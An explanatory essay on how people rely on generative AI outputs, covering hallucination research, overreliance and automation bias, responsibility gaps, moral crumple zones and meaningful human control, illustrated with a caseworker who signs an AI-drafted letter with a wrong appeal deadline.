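# Human control and responsibility for decisions when people rely on generative AI

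## What relying on an AI output involves

Generative AI systems produce new text, computer code, images or speech in response to a request. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used them to write letters, summarise files, suggest diagnoses and repair programs, and have acted on the results. Vendors, employers and professional bodies usually require users to check the output and keep the final judgement. The final judgement is a person's own decision about whether to accept an AI output and act on it, made with the ability to check the output and refuse it.

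Most of the outputs at issue are text, and the way a language model produces text explains much about its mistakes. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing so that it can assign a probability to any string of words and continue a request with a likely one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses which errors to expect from this procedure. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the training text mentions someone's birthday once or never, the model has only the general form of a date to go on. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its three attempts gave dates in July, June and January, all wrong, as he was born in the autumn.

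Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. In the sorting task, half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors, and the model's own probabilities are used to tell them apart. The model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus two corrections. One correction is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones (each birthday has 364 wrong answers), and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, the model sorts them badly and therefore also makes errors when writing. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

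Later stages of training aim to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. They extend their analysis to systems that search for information before answering. The analysis gives reasons to expect such errors and a minimum rate for them after the first stage of training, but it cannot be used to determine how often a particular product errs today.

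Errors in a model's output are hard to detect because fabricated content appears in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*. A junior colleague who was unsure of a date might leave a gap in the draft or a question mark in the margin, but the model's draft has no such sign of doubt.

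In a hypothetical case, a caseworker in a benefits office has to tell an applicant that the office has refused his claim. An AI system drafts the letter from the file. The draft is courteous and well organized, and it sets out the decision, the reasons and the right of appeal. But it gives the applicant 60 days to appeal, when the law allows only 30. The caseworker reads the whole letter, thinks it sounds right, and signs it. The applicant appeals on day 45, and the tribunal rejects the appeal as late.

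A caseworker can spot a misspelling by rereading an AI-drafted letter, but a wrong appeal deadline, like a wrong birthday, has to be checked against another source. Thirty days and sixty days both appear in many genuine letters, so the caseworker has to check the statute to find out which applies.

### Following and overriding

A person relies on an AI output when they act on it. The caseworker relied on the draft when she signed, regardless of what she thought of it. Whether her reliance was appropriate depends on whether the output was right and whether she followed it or overrode it with her own answer.

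| | The person follows the output | The person overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| The AI is wrong | Overreliance | Correct override |

The signed letter is a case of overreliance. If the caseworker had looked up the rule and changed 60 days to 30, she would have made a correct override. Underreliance can also harm people. Suppose the law had recently changed to 60 days and the draft said so, but the caseworker changed it to 30 from memory. An applicant who took five weeks to find a lawyer might then think the deadline had passed and never appeal. Reliance is appropriate only when the person both accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones.

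A caseworker can do well on this table without judging anything. If 95 drafts in 100 are right and she signs all 100 unread, 95 of her letters are correct. An office that looked only at the share of correct letters might think her careful. Researchers can make the same mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 16 reported the accuracy of the final decision. Accuracy alone does not show whether a person can tell good advice from bad or just goes along with a good system.

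To measure the difference, many experimenters ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, she can switch to the AI's answer (correct AI reliance) or keep her own (incorrect self-reliance). When she starts out right and the AI is wrong, she can keep her answer (correct self-reliance) or switch, which is the only outcome the paper calls overreliance. Two ratios summarise the results. If a participant was wrong in 20 cases where the AI was right, and switched in 15 of them, her relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20. If she was right in 10 cases where the AI was wrong, and kept her answer in 4, her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10. Someone who always defers to the AI scores perfectly on the first ratio and zero on the second, so the two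 ratios reveal deference that a single accuracy figure can hide.

The two-step method requires people to give their own answer first, as participants did in 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies. The caseworker saw the AI's draft first, as people often do in everyday use of generative AI, and never formed her own view about the deadline. Two-step experiments measure whether people abandon a judgement they have already made, so they don't address the concern in her office, which is whether she makes one at all.

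Reliance is harder to judge when the output is a letter, which may contain thirty statements of which one is wrong. A caseworker who rewrites the opening and softens the tone but leaves the wrong deadline in place has both overridden the draft and overrelied on it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures were developed for systems that output a single label, such as yes or no, and that the few studies of language models mostly asked people to judge whether single factual statements were true. The table works for a letter only if one applies it to each statement separately. Some requests, such as advice on whether to leave a job, may have no right answer to enter in the table. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests asking instead whether the AI's advice was better than, similar to or worse than what the person would have reached alone.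 By that measure, a caseworker who would have written 60 days herself has not overrelied on the AI, even though the applicant still loses his appeal.

### Automation bias, complacency and trust

Psychologists studied people's errors with automated systems long before language models existed, mostly in aviation and other work where an operator watches instruments. They used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour an automated output over contradicting information or one's own checking. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes two errors that result from this bias. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without verifying it or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

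In one of Skitka's experiments, which tested for both errors, students performed a simulated flight task with gauges, a map and an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events, and a student who didn't respond to one of these made an omission error. For six other events, the aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted, and following the recommendation counted as a commission error.

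Signing a letter with the wrong deadline is a commission error. An omission error could occur if the office also runs a program that highlights doubtful passages in each draft. Suppose the program highlights a sentence about income but not the deadline, and the caseworker checks only what is highlighted. This error doesn't fit naturally in the two-by-two table because the program made no suggestion about the deadline for her to accept or reject. An office that counted only accepted and rejected suggestions would miss it.

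The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must account for their decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says that fluent prose could plausibly make the bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

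Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate and the stakes warrant. A caseworker who verifies one letter in fifty may be checking enough if the system errs once in a hundred thousand letters and an error means only that the applicant has to buy another stamp. If one letter in twenty gives a wrong deadline, she is complacent to check only one in fifty, even in a week when every draft happens to be right.

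Researchers disagree about where complacency ends and automation bias begins. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, attributes both commission and omission errors to automation bias and links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for the operator's attention. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, repeats an older definition by Kathleen Mosier and others, in which the automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition comes close to treating complacency as part of automation bias.

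It is more useful to distinguish failing to check an output from checking it and still giving it too much weight. A caseworker who never opens the statute because the drafts have always been fine is complacent. One who opens it, sees that its "30 days" contradicts the draft, and signs anyway on the assumption that the draft reflects some amendment shows automation bias. More time to check might help the first caseworker but would do little for the second. Earlier research on automation does much to explain why people come to check less.

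*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is conduct. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, as is usually the case with a language model. But people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, and sometimes because they have no choice. A caseworker with forty letters to send by five o'clock may sincerely say in a survey that she distrusts the drafting system, yet sign every draft. Her answer is evidence of her attitude, but finding out how much she relies on the system would require looking at the letters.

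### Responsibility and the person's position

When the applicant loses his appeal, someone will ask who is responsible, and the word has at least three meanings.

Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the outcome. That includes the model's output, the developer's choices, the manager who bought the system, the quota of forty letters a day, and the signature. Software can be causally responsible, just as a faulty gauge can.

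Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or owes an explanation. Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. The caseworker could have checked the deadline, and she knew that applicants depend on it. But if her manager allowed her only ninety seconds per letter, part of the blame plausibly shifts to him, even though her signature had the same effect.

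Legal responsibility depends on the consequences a legal system attaches to the event, such as a duty to reopen the appeal, compensation or professional discipline. It can fall on parties who did nothing blameworthy. An employer may have to answer for an employee's mistake even if it trained her well, and a caseworker may be morally at fault but owe the applicant nothing in law. Many policies say that "the user remains responsible", which might therefore be a prediction about liability, a claim about blame or an instruction to be careful. An argument that supports one of these readings may not support the others.

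How much control a person has also depends on the role the office gives her. With a human in the loop, an output takes effect only after a person approves it, so no letter leaves until the caseworker signs it. With a human on the loop, the system sends the letters itself, but she monitors them and can stop one. With a human over the loop, she rarely or never sees individual letters. She decides which kinds of letter the system may send, sets the standard they must meet and reviews the results, perhaps by checking a sample each month. Writers use these labels loosely, especially the last one.

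Of these positions, being in the loop gives a person the most formal control, but not always the most control in practice. A caseworker who signs forty letters an hour may catch fewer wrong deadlines than a supervisor over the loop who checks every deadline in a monthly sample against the statute and has the template changed. "In the loop" describes only a person's place in the process, so someone in the loop may approve letters without reading them. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control, a more demanding standard than required approval, start from much the same worry.

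The caseworker's signature therefore raises two questions. Should a person keep the final judgement over what an AI system produces, even when the system is usually right and checking is slow? And do the people who formally keep that judgement exercise it in practice? The first is a moral question about what people owe one another, and the second is a question of fact, but the answer to each affects the other. If people had a duty to judge the output but seldom managed to do so, the caseworker would be blamed for the wrong deadline and the applicant would be no better protected than he was before she signed.

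## The argument that a person must keep the final judgement

The case for leaving the final judgement with a person has three premises and a conclusion.

1. When an act has serious consequences for someone, there must be somebody who can give reasons for it and bear the consequences if it was wrong.
2. A generative model can do neither.
3. A person can do both only for content that they have understood and endorsed.
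4. So a person must judge an AI output, and endorse or refuse it, before it takes effect.

The opening premise describes what people ordinarily expect. An applicant who loses his benefits can ask why, and he expects an answer from someone who might change her mind if he shows that she has the facts wrong. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established* (2026), a paper on interpreting material with generative AI, sets three conditions for taking responsibility for a judgement: it belongs to an identifiable person or group, they can state their reasons, and counterexamples can change it. The premise covers only acts with serious consequences because nobody needs to meet these conditions for something like a list of rhymes.

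A chatbot's ability to produce a reason for almost anything doesn't by itself refute the premise about models. If the caseworker types "why 60 days?", she will get a sensible paragraph about giving applicants enough time, or perhaps an apology and a new figure. But the paragraph is another output, and it may have no connection with whatever produced the figure. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which discusses language models as advisers, points out that people can describe a model's general tendencies but can't easily say why it chose a particular word. No one can discipline a model or make it pay compensation, either.

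Scientific journals already apply this reasoning. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends four criteria for authorship. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) judged that a language model could arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the analysis and drafting the manuscript, but could not meet the criterion that authors be accountable for the work's accuracy and integrity. *Nature* and *Science* refuse to list models as authors for this reason.

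The argument depends most on the premise about understanding and endorsement. Without it, the argument shows only that somebody must be answerable, and an office could satisfy that by naming a manager who answers for every letter without reading any. It is also the easiest premise to doubt, because people can deserve blame for things they never understood. Khomkhunsorn (2025) notes in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that a driver who gets drunk and kills someone is to blame even if he had no control of the car at the time, because he could foresee the risk. A caseworker who signs letters unread may likewise deserve blame for a wrong deadline that she never noticed, but she can't tell the applicant why the letter gave him 60 days. The premise is therefore true of giving reasons but false of bearing consequences, so an office that only wants someone to bear the consequences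 doesn't need anyone's judgement.

The word "before" in the conclusion has to be justified, since the caseworker could work out the reasons after a complaint. That might be enough for a letter that the office can withdraw. It did not help the applicant who appealed on day 45, because he had lost his right of appeal by the time anyone looked.

### Four grounds for the demand

People who defend the final judgement may be defending any of four things, and each of them covers a different range of outputs.

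Answerability means being able to give reasons for a judgement and respond to objections. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) starts with its everyday form, in which friends and colleagues ask each other why they did things, often without meaning to blame, and come to understand each other better. Public officials owe more formal answers to a forum that can question them and impose consequences. The argument from answerability doesn't apply to private tasks such as writing a packing list for one's own holiday. It does apply to official decisions, even when the AI's output is right, because an applicant who is correctly refused still deserves to know why.

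Knowledge of the particular case matters because a model has only the information that someone gave it or that it can look up. A caseworker who has met the applicant may know that he was in hospital when the forms arrived. Officials who dealt directly with the public used to have wide discretion to act on such facts. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, digital systems moved much of that discretion to the IT experts who translate legislation into software and the analysts who manage the data. This argument supports human judgement only where the person knows something that the system doesn't, so it doesn't apply to a reviewer in another city who sees the same file as the model.

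The most practical reason for a person to keep the final judgement is to correct errors. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) acknowledges that careful prompting makes an accurate output more likely but can't rule out fabrication. Somebody therefore has to look for the errors that remain. This argument applies to any output, such as a deadline, a dosage or a line of code, that the reviewer can test against a standard. But if reviewers miss most errors, or replace right answers with wrong ones, it becomes a reason to remove them from the process. It also weakens as models improve, unlike the argument that an applicant is owed an explanation.

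Finally, people have an interest in governing their own lives. Someone who is wondering whether to leave her job has reason to decide for herself, even if a model would choose better by some measure, because she will live with the choice. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that users may treat a system as a collaborator and defer to its "judgments", even when they know that it lacks understanding. It suggests that systems could be designed to disclose the assumptions and values behind an output, to help users reach their own decisions. The interest in governing one's own life favours the patient's judgement over the doctor's in a choice between treatments, and it gives a caseworker no special claim to decide about an applicant's benefits.

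| Output | Answerability | Knowledge of the case | Correction of errors | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter refusing a benefit | Yes | If the caseworker knows more than the file contains | Yes | Not for the caseworker |
| Suggested diagnosis | Yes | If the doctor has examined the patient | If the doctor can recognise a mistake | For the patient, when choosing a treatment |
| Repair to a payment program | Yes, to customers and colleagues | If the programmer knows how the firm uses it | Yes | No |
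| Advice on leaving a job | Only to people whom the choice affects | Yes | Only for its factual claims | Yes |
| Holiday packing list | No | A little | Yes, but little is at stake | Hardly |

Evidence that reviewers catch few errors would therefore weaken the case for having programmers approve repairs much more than the case for letting people make their own career decisions.

### Responsibility gaps

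If nobody judges an output and it causes harm, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this problem its name. It starts from the usual view that responsibility requires control and knowledge, which gives clear answers for ordinary machines. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Control passes to the user through operating instructions, written or commonly understood, from which he learns what to expect.

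A machine that keeps learning after it is sold can change how it behaves. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust themselves to the flow of passengers. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also couldn't have designed the errors out, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a growing number of cases in which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

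Unlike these lifts, a typical language model has parameters that its developer fixes before release. It is hard to predict for other reasons, including its opacity and the endless variety of requests that people make. *Irresponsible Counselors* argues that the gap appears here too, partly because engineers, product designers, service providers, regulators and users all have some influence on the result, but none of them controls a specific output. Each can point to the system's complexity to reduce their own share of responsibility, which the paper calls "mutual deflection". *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes a "proxy gap", in which a generative agent acts on a user's behalf although the user understands little of how it works and has little influence over what it does.

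Matthias considered closing the gap by having a person judge every output, but dismissed this as the "trivial solution". His example was a program that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check every result, nobody would need the program. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash because he can't get a doctor's appointment wouldn't need the chatbot if a doctor could check its answers. This objection doesn't apply to the benefits office, which employs people who could check the letters.

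Some philosophers deny that there is any gap in blame. Khomkhunsorn argues that Matthias set the standard of control too high, and that partial or indirect control is enough for blame. If everyone took proper care and harm still occurred, nobody deserves blame, so there is no gap, just as nobody is at fault when an attentive driver hits a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. Khomkhunsorn is more worried about accountability. People who rely heavily on an automated system may stop seeing its results as their own and so feel no need to explain them.

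Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat the lack of anyone to blame as one of four responsibility gaps, all of which could occur in the benefits office. This culpability gap occurs if everyone who contributed to the wrong deadline has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability occurs if the caseworker can't explain the letter to the applicant because she doesn't understand how the system produced it. A gap in public accountability occurs if the public can't find out why the office acts as it does because a private contractor built the system and refuses to disclose how it works. The gap in active responsibility concerns duties that people have before anything goes wrong. The manager who bought the software may have thought only about savings and not realised that he should ask what a wrong deadline would do to an applicant.

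A caseworker who checks the letter against the statute can explain the deadline, so her judgement helps with moral accountability. But she can't force the contractor to disclose anything or take over the manager's duties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations caused harms with no clear culprit long before AI, which is known as the problem of many hands. They criticise writers who call the responsibility gap unsolvable, those who dismiss it, and those who expect a single technical or legal measure to close it. The last criticism would apply to a rule that someone must sign every letter.

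### Less credit, but still blame

A person can be blamed for a bad output without having done enough to deserve credit for a good one. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that on traditional theories, recklessness or negligence is enough for blame, even if the person intended no harm. Credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. A student who gets an excellent essay from a one-line prompt deserves little credit for it. If the essay libels a classmate and he publishes it, the fact that he did little work doesn't excuse him.

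Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that users "may deserve less credit" for good outcomes, and that society might be justified in holding them accountable for careless errors. This doesn't mean users deserve all the blame, and the researchers also recommend that developers reduce the risks and that institutions train their users.

Credit can also vary with what the user contributes. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, imagine two people using an image generator. Jake types "cat on a mat" and accepts whatever appears, while Jo refines her prompts until she has exactly the picture she wanted. Jo has a strong claim to be one of her picture's creators, but Jake's claim to his is weak because a different random starting point would have given him a very different cat and he would have been just as happy. By the same reasoning, a caseworker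 who finds and corrects the wrong deadline earns credit for the correction, but not for the courteous prose around it.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect the asymmetry to cause "achievement gaps" at work, in which people who supervise models can't claim the models' good results as their own achievements. A caseworker might get little credit for approving thousands of good drafts, then take the blame for a single bad one. That gives her a reason to check carefully, but it also seems like a bad deal for her.

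### Deferring to a better judge

People often act on expert advice that they don't understand, and they are often right to. A patient takes the tablets his doctor prescribes without studying pharmacology. If a model is more reliable on benefits law than the caseworker, it seems odd to require her to endorse its answers. Matthias similarly thought that an operator cannot supervise a machine that has better information than he does, as with flight control systems that use radar.

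One reply is that when the patient defers to his doctor, a person has still made the judgement. The doctor understood the prescription, can explain it, and could lose her licence over it. If the caseworker defers to a model, nobody has judged the letter. But this reply would also count against relying on thermometers and calculators, since nobody judges each reading. People can rely on these instruments because they know roughly how reliable they are and when they fail. This suggests the weaker premise that a user can answer for her decision to rely on the model without having judged the content. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept something similar about a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians. They hold him accountable for deciding to use it, even if he couldn't have explained what it would do.

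Whether the weaker premise is enough depends on what the affected person is entitled to ask. If someone questions the translation of a leaflet about opening hours, the office can reasonably answer, "we test the system every month and it is nearly always right". That answer is inadequate for an applicant who asks why the office refused his claim, because it contains nothing about his case. So where the model judges more accurately than a person, the objection defeats the appeal to error correction, but the office still owes the applicant an explanation.

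### Letting the developer or the office answer

Perhaps the developer or the caseworker's employer could answer in her place. Khosrowi and colleagues hold that developers have high-level control over a system's general tendencies and are responsible for them, although they usually have no direct part in producing a specific output. A developer might therefore be able to explain why its model sometimes invents dates and what it has done about the problem, but not the decision on this applicant's claim.

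The office is in a better position to give reasons for a decision, since it chose the system, sets the workload and holds the file. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* argues that an institution shares responsibility with users if it allows AI outputs in consequential work without any way of verifying them. But an office can give reasons only through its staff, so someone has to open the file, understand the decision, and then defend or withdraw it.

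That person could be a complaints officer instead of the caseworker who sent the letter. The objection therefore succeeds in part. For decisions that the office can easily reverse, someone else can make the judgement later, provided the applicant knows whom to ask. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established* likewise accepts that several people may share responsibility, as long as others can still tell who is responsible for what. If the applicant can't tell, the caseworker, the office and the developer can each send him to the others.

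### Too many outputs to judge

If the office sends 2,000 letters a day, spending 90 seconds on each would take 50 hours of staff time. Spending ten minutes on each, which may be necessary to consult the file and the statute, would take more than 330 hours, or a full day's work for over forty people. Matthias already noted that human supervision is sometimes impossible for economic reasons, or because a machine handles too many variables too quickly, as when it controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

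*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes the same pressure in offices where AI agents give people more work to review. It says Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Such a rule protects quality only if the senior engineers have time to read what they approve.

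The argument covers only acts with serious consequences, though, so the office could send appointment reminders without staff reading them and reserve staff time for refusals. It could also have a supervisor check only a sample of letters. Sampling can catch a wrong deadline that recurs, but it is likely to miss the one applicant who was in hospital, so it helps much more with correcting errors than with understanding a particular case.

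If the office can't judge even the refusals properly, the argument implies that it should send fewer of them or hire more people. That duty falls on the office, because the caseworker can't be at fault for failing to do the impossible. Matthias thought that most citizens would not accept giving up tasks such as planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis, which simpler machines can't perform. Benefits offices differ because they wrote refusal letters long before language models existed.

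### The user as scapegoat

If a person has the final say in name only, their role may do nothing except provide someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

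One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators switched off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

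Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two relatively young pilots who had mostly flown aircraft that need more monitoring than manual flying. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other planes. Elish adds that certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially fail. US regulations still make the pilot the "final authority" on operating an aircraft, even though software controls it for most of a flight.

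Elish selected these accident histories, and the press coverage of each, to illustrate a concept. They show that the public can blame people who had little control, but not how often this happens, and she leaves legal liability aside. She also describes a contrasting case from the 1980s, in which a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians rapidly entered an incorrect series of commands. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians.

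The caseworker with 90 seconds per letter could easily end up like the pilots. Because she signed the letter, both the vendor and her manager can say that she approved it. A defender of the argument can reply that her signature isn't enough, because the argument requires a person to understand and endorse the content. A caseworker without time to read the letter has done neither, so her office breaks the rule when it treats her signature as a judgement. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people should take the blame only if they had a fair capacity to avoid the wrong. They propose meaningful human control, with its conditions of tracking and tracing, as a way to prevent scapegoating without letting everyone escape responsibility.

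The reply works only if the office gives the caseworker enough time, access to the statute and real authority to reject a draft. If the office can't provide these, it would do better to tell applicants that nobody has checked their letters. According to the column in The Straits Times, an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than its clear absence. An applicant who knows that nobody has checked his letter at least has a reason to look up the deadline himself.

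## Meaningful human control and how it differs from a final sign-off

About a decade before language models could draft letters for caseworkers to sign, campaigners worried that soldiers might approve attacks without really controlling them. In 2011, UK Ministry of Defence guidance on unmanned aircraft suggested that letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human, would be a small technical step and could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, replied that every individual attack should be under "meaningful human control". Ministers had already promised that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 thought this promise too vague because a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that alone was clearly not enough.

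The paper listed three requirements for each attack. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer's instructions.

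Governments soon took up the phrase. In May 2014, delegations from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* names Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as strong supporters of human control over individual attacks. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for the phrase's appeal. It didn't rule out all autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could use it without agreeing on a definition of "autonomous".

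Many people shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that this left unclear whether people were meant to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. A benefits office faces the same ambiguity, because it could try to control each letter or the system that drafts them.

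### The philosophical account

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply the theory that policymakers lacked. They began with the old free will problem of how people can be responsible for actions that have causes in their genes, brains and upbringing. Compatibilists answer that people can be responsible for such actions if they had the right kind of control over them. This view suits decisions that involve machines, because it doesn't make responsibility depend on a special human power that disappears whenever someone delegates a decision.

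The two philosophers built on a compatibilist theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, which requires two things. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances it would allow her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic man doesn't meet this condition if he sees that he ought to go into the street to help someone, but his phobia would keep him indoors however good the reason. Second, the process must be the person's own, which means that she understands that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for them. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is therefore still responsible for the decision.

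Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on what goes on in one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and the machine together as the process that leads to the action, and they adapt the two parts into the conditions of tracking and tracing.

### Tracking: responding to the right reasons

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software separates people from the effects of the system's decisions.

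The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with someone watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. She goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer win match point, and switches off the television. But rain had interrupted play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. When play resumes, Federer does win. Her belief that he won this year's final is true, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same if he had lost.

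If P is some fact and M is a method for finding out about it, M tracks P when two conditionals hold:

- If P were true, M would report that P is true.
- If P were false, M would not report that P is true.

A drafting system tracks the appeal deadline if its letters give 30 days when the legal deadline is 30 days, and would give a different figure if the legal deadline were different. It must also track the relevant people's reasons, so that its behaviour would change if they had good reason to want something else.

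A system can give correct answers without tracking anything relevant. In one of the 2018 paper's examples, an image classifier appears to distinguish wolves from huskies but is detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It therefore labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. A drafting system could similarly write "60 days" because most of the letters it learned from concerned a benefit with a 60-day limit. Most of its letters might be right, so its monthly accuracy figure could look excellent. To find the fault, the office would have to change the type of benefit in a test file and see whether the deadline changed too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do allow for imperfect systems, with a reasonable threshold of reliability that depends on the purpose.

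The reasons must be human, but they can belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policymakers rather than to the person using the system. An automated car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, and perhaps some unwritten conventions, but not its owner's eccentric reading of them. A drafting system that follows the statute may therefore be under meaningful human control even if it ignores the caseworker's preferences.

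Which reasons are relevant is itself a moral question. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up an argument that tracking concerns normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates the person in charge. If a benefits manager mainly wants to clear the queue, a system that served only that aim would not, on this view, be under meaningful control.

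This is hard to reconcile with one of the 2018 paper's own cases, in which a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon satisfies both conditions, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is clearly culpable. They conclude that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. The normative reading sets a more demanding standard, but it makes "control" depend partly on whether the controller's aims are good.

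### Tracing: somebody who understands

The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, to understand two things or be in a position to understand them:

- what the system can do and what effects its use may have
- that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for what it does

The same person has to meet both parts at once. In another of the paper's military cases, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Between them, the two groups know everything they need to, but there is still a responsibility gap.

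The person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of harm. A pilot may be unable to intervene when a collision-avoidance system takes over, but he should have checked beforehand that his equipment would let him do his duty, or had someone else inspect it. If he did and the system still failed, responsibility may trace back to its designers, who also have a duty to build the system so that users can check it.

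Legal rules alone can't create this understanding. The paper lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, the risk of an enemy tampering with its software, and the training of the people who monitor it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders could assess all this under present conditions, whatever the official procedures are. They add that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, so it isn't only a way to find someone to blame afterwards.

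### Must someone approve each output?

Writers disagree about whether meaningful human control requires a person to make the last decision. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits the concept to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven and describes its main principle as humans having "the final say" over a weapon's lethal choices. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes the concept as a way for humans to exert control even when they aren't operating the system.

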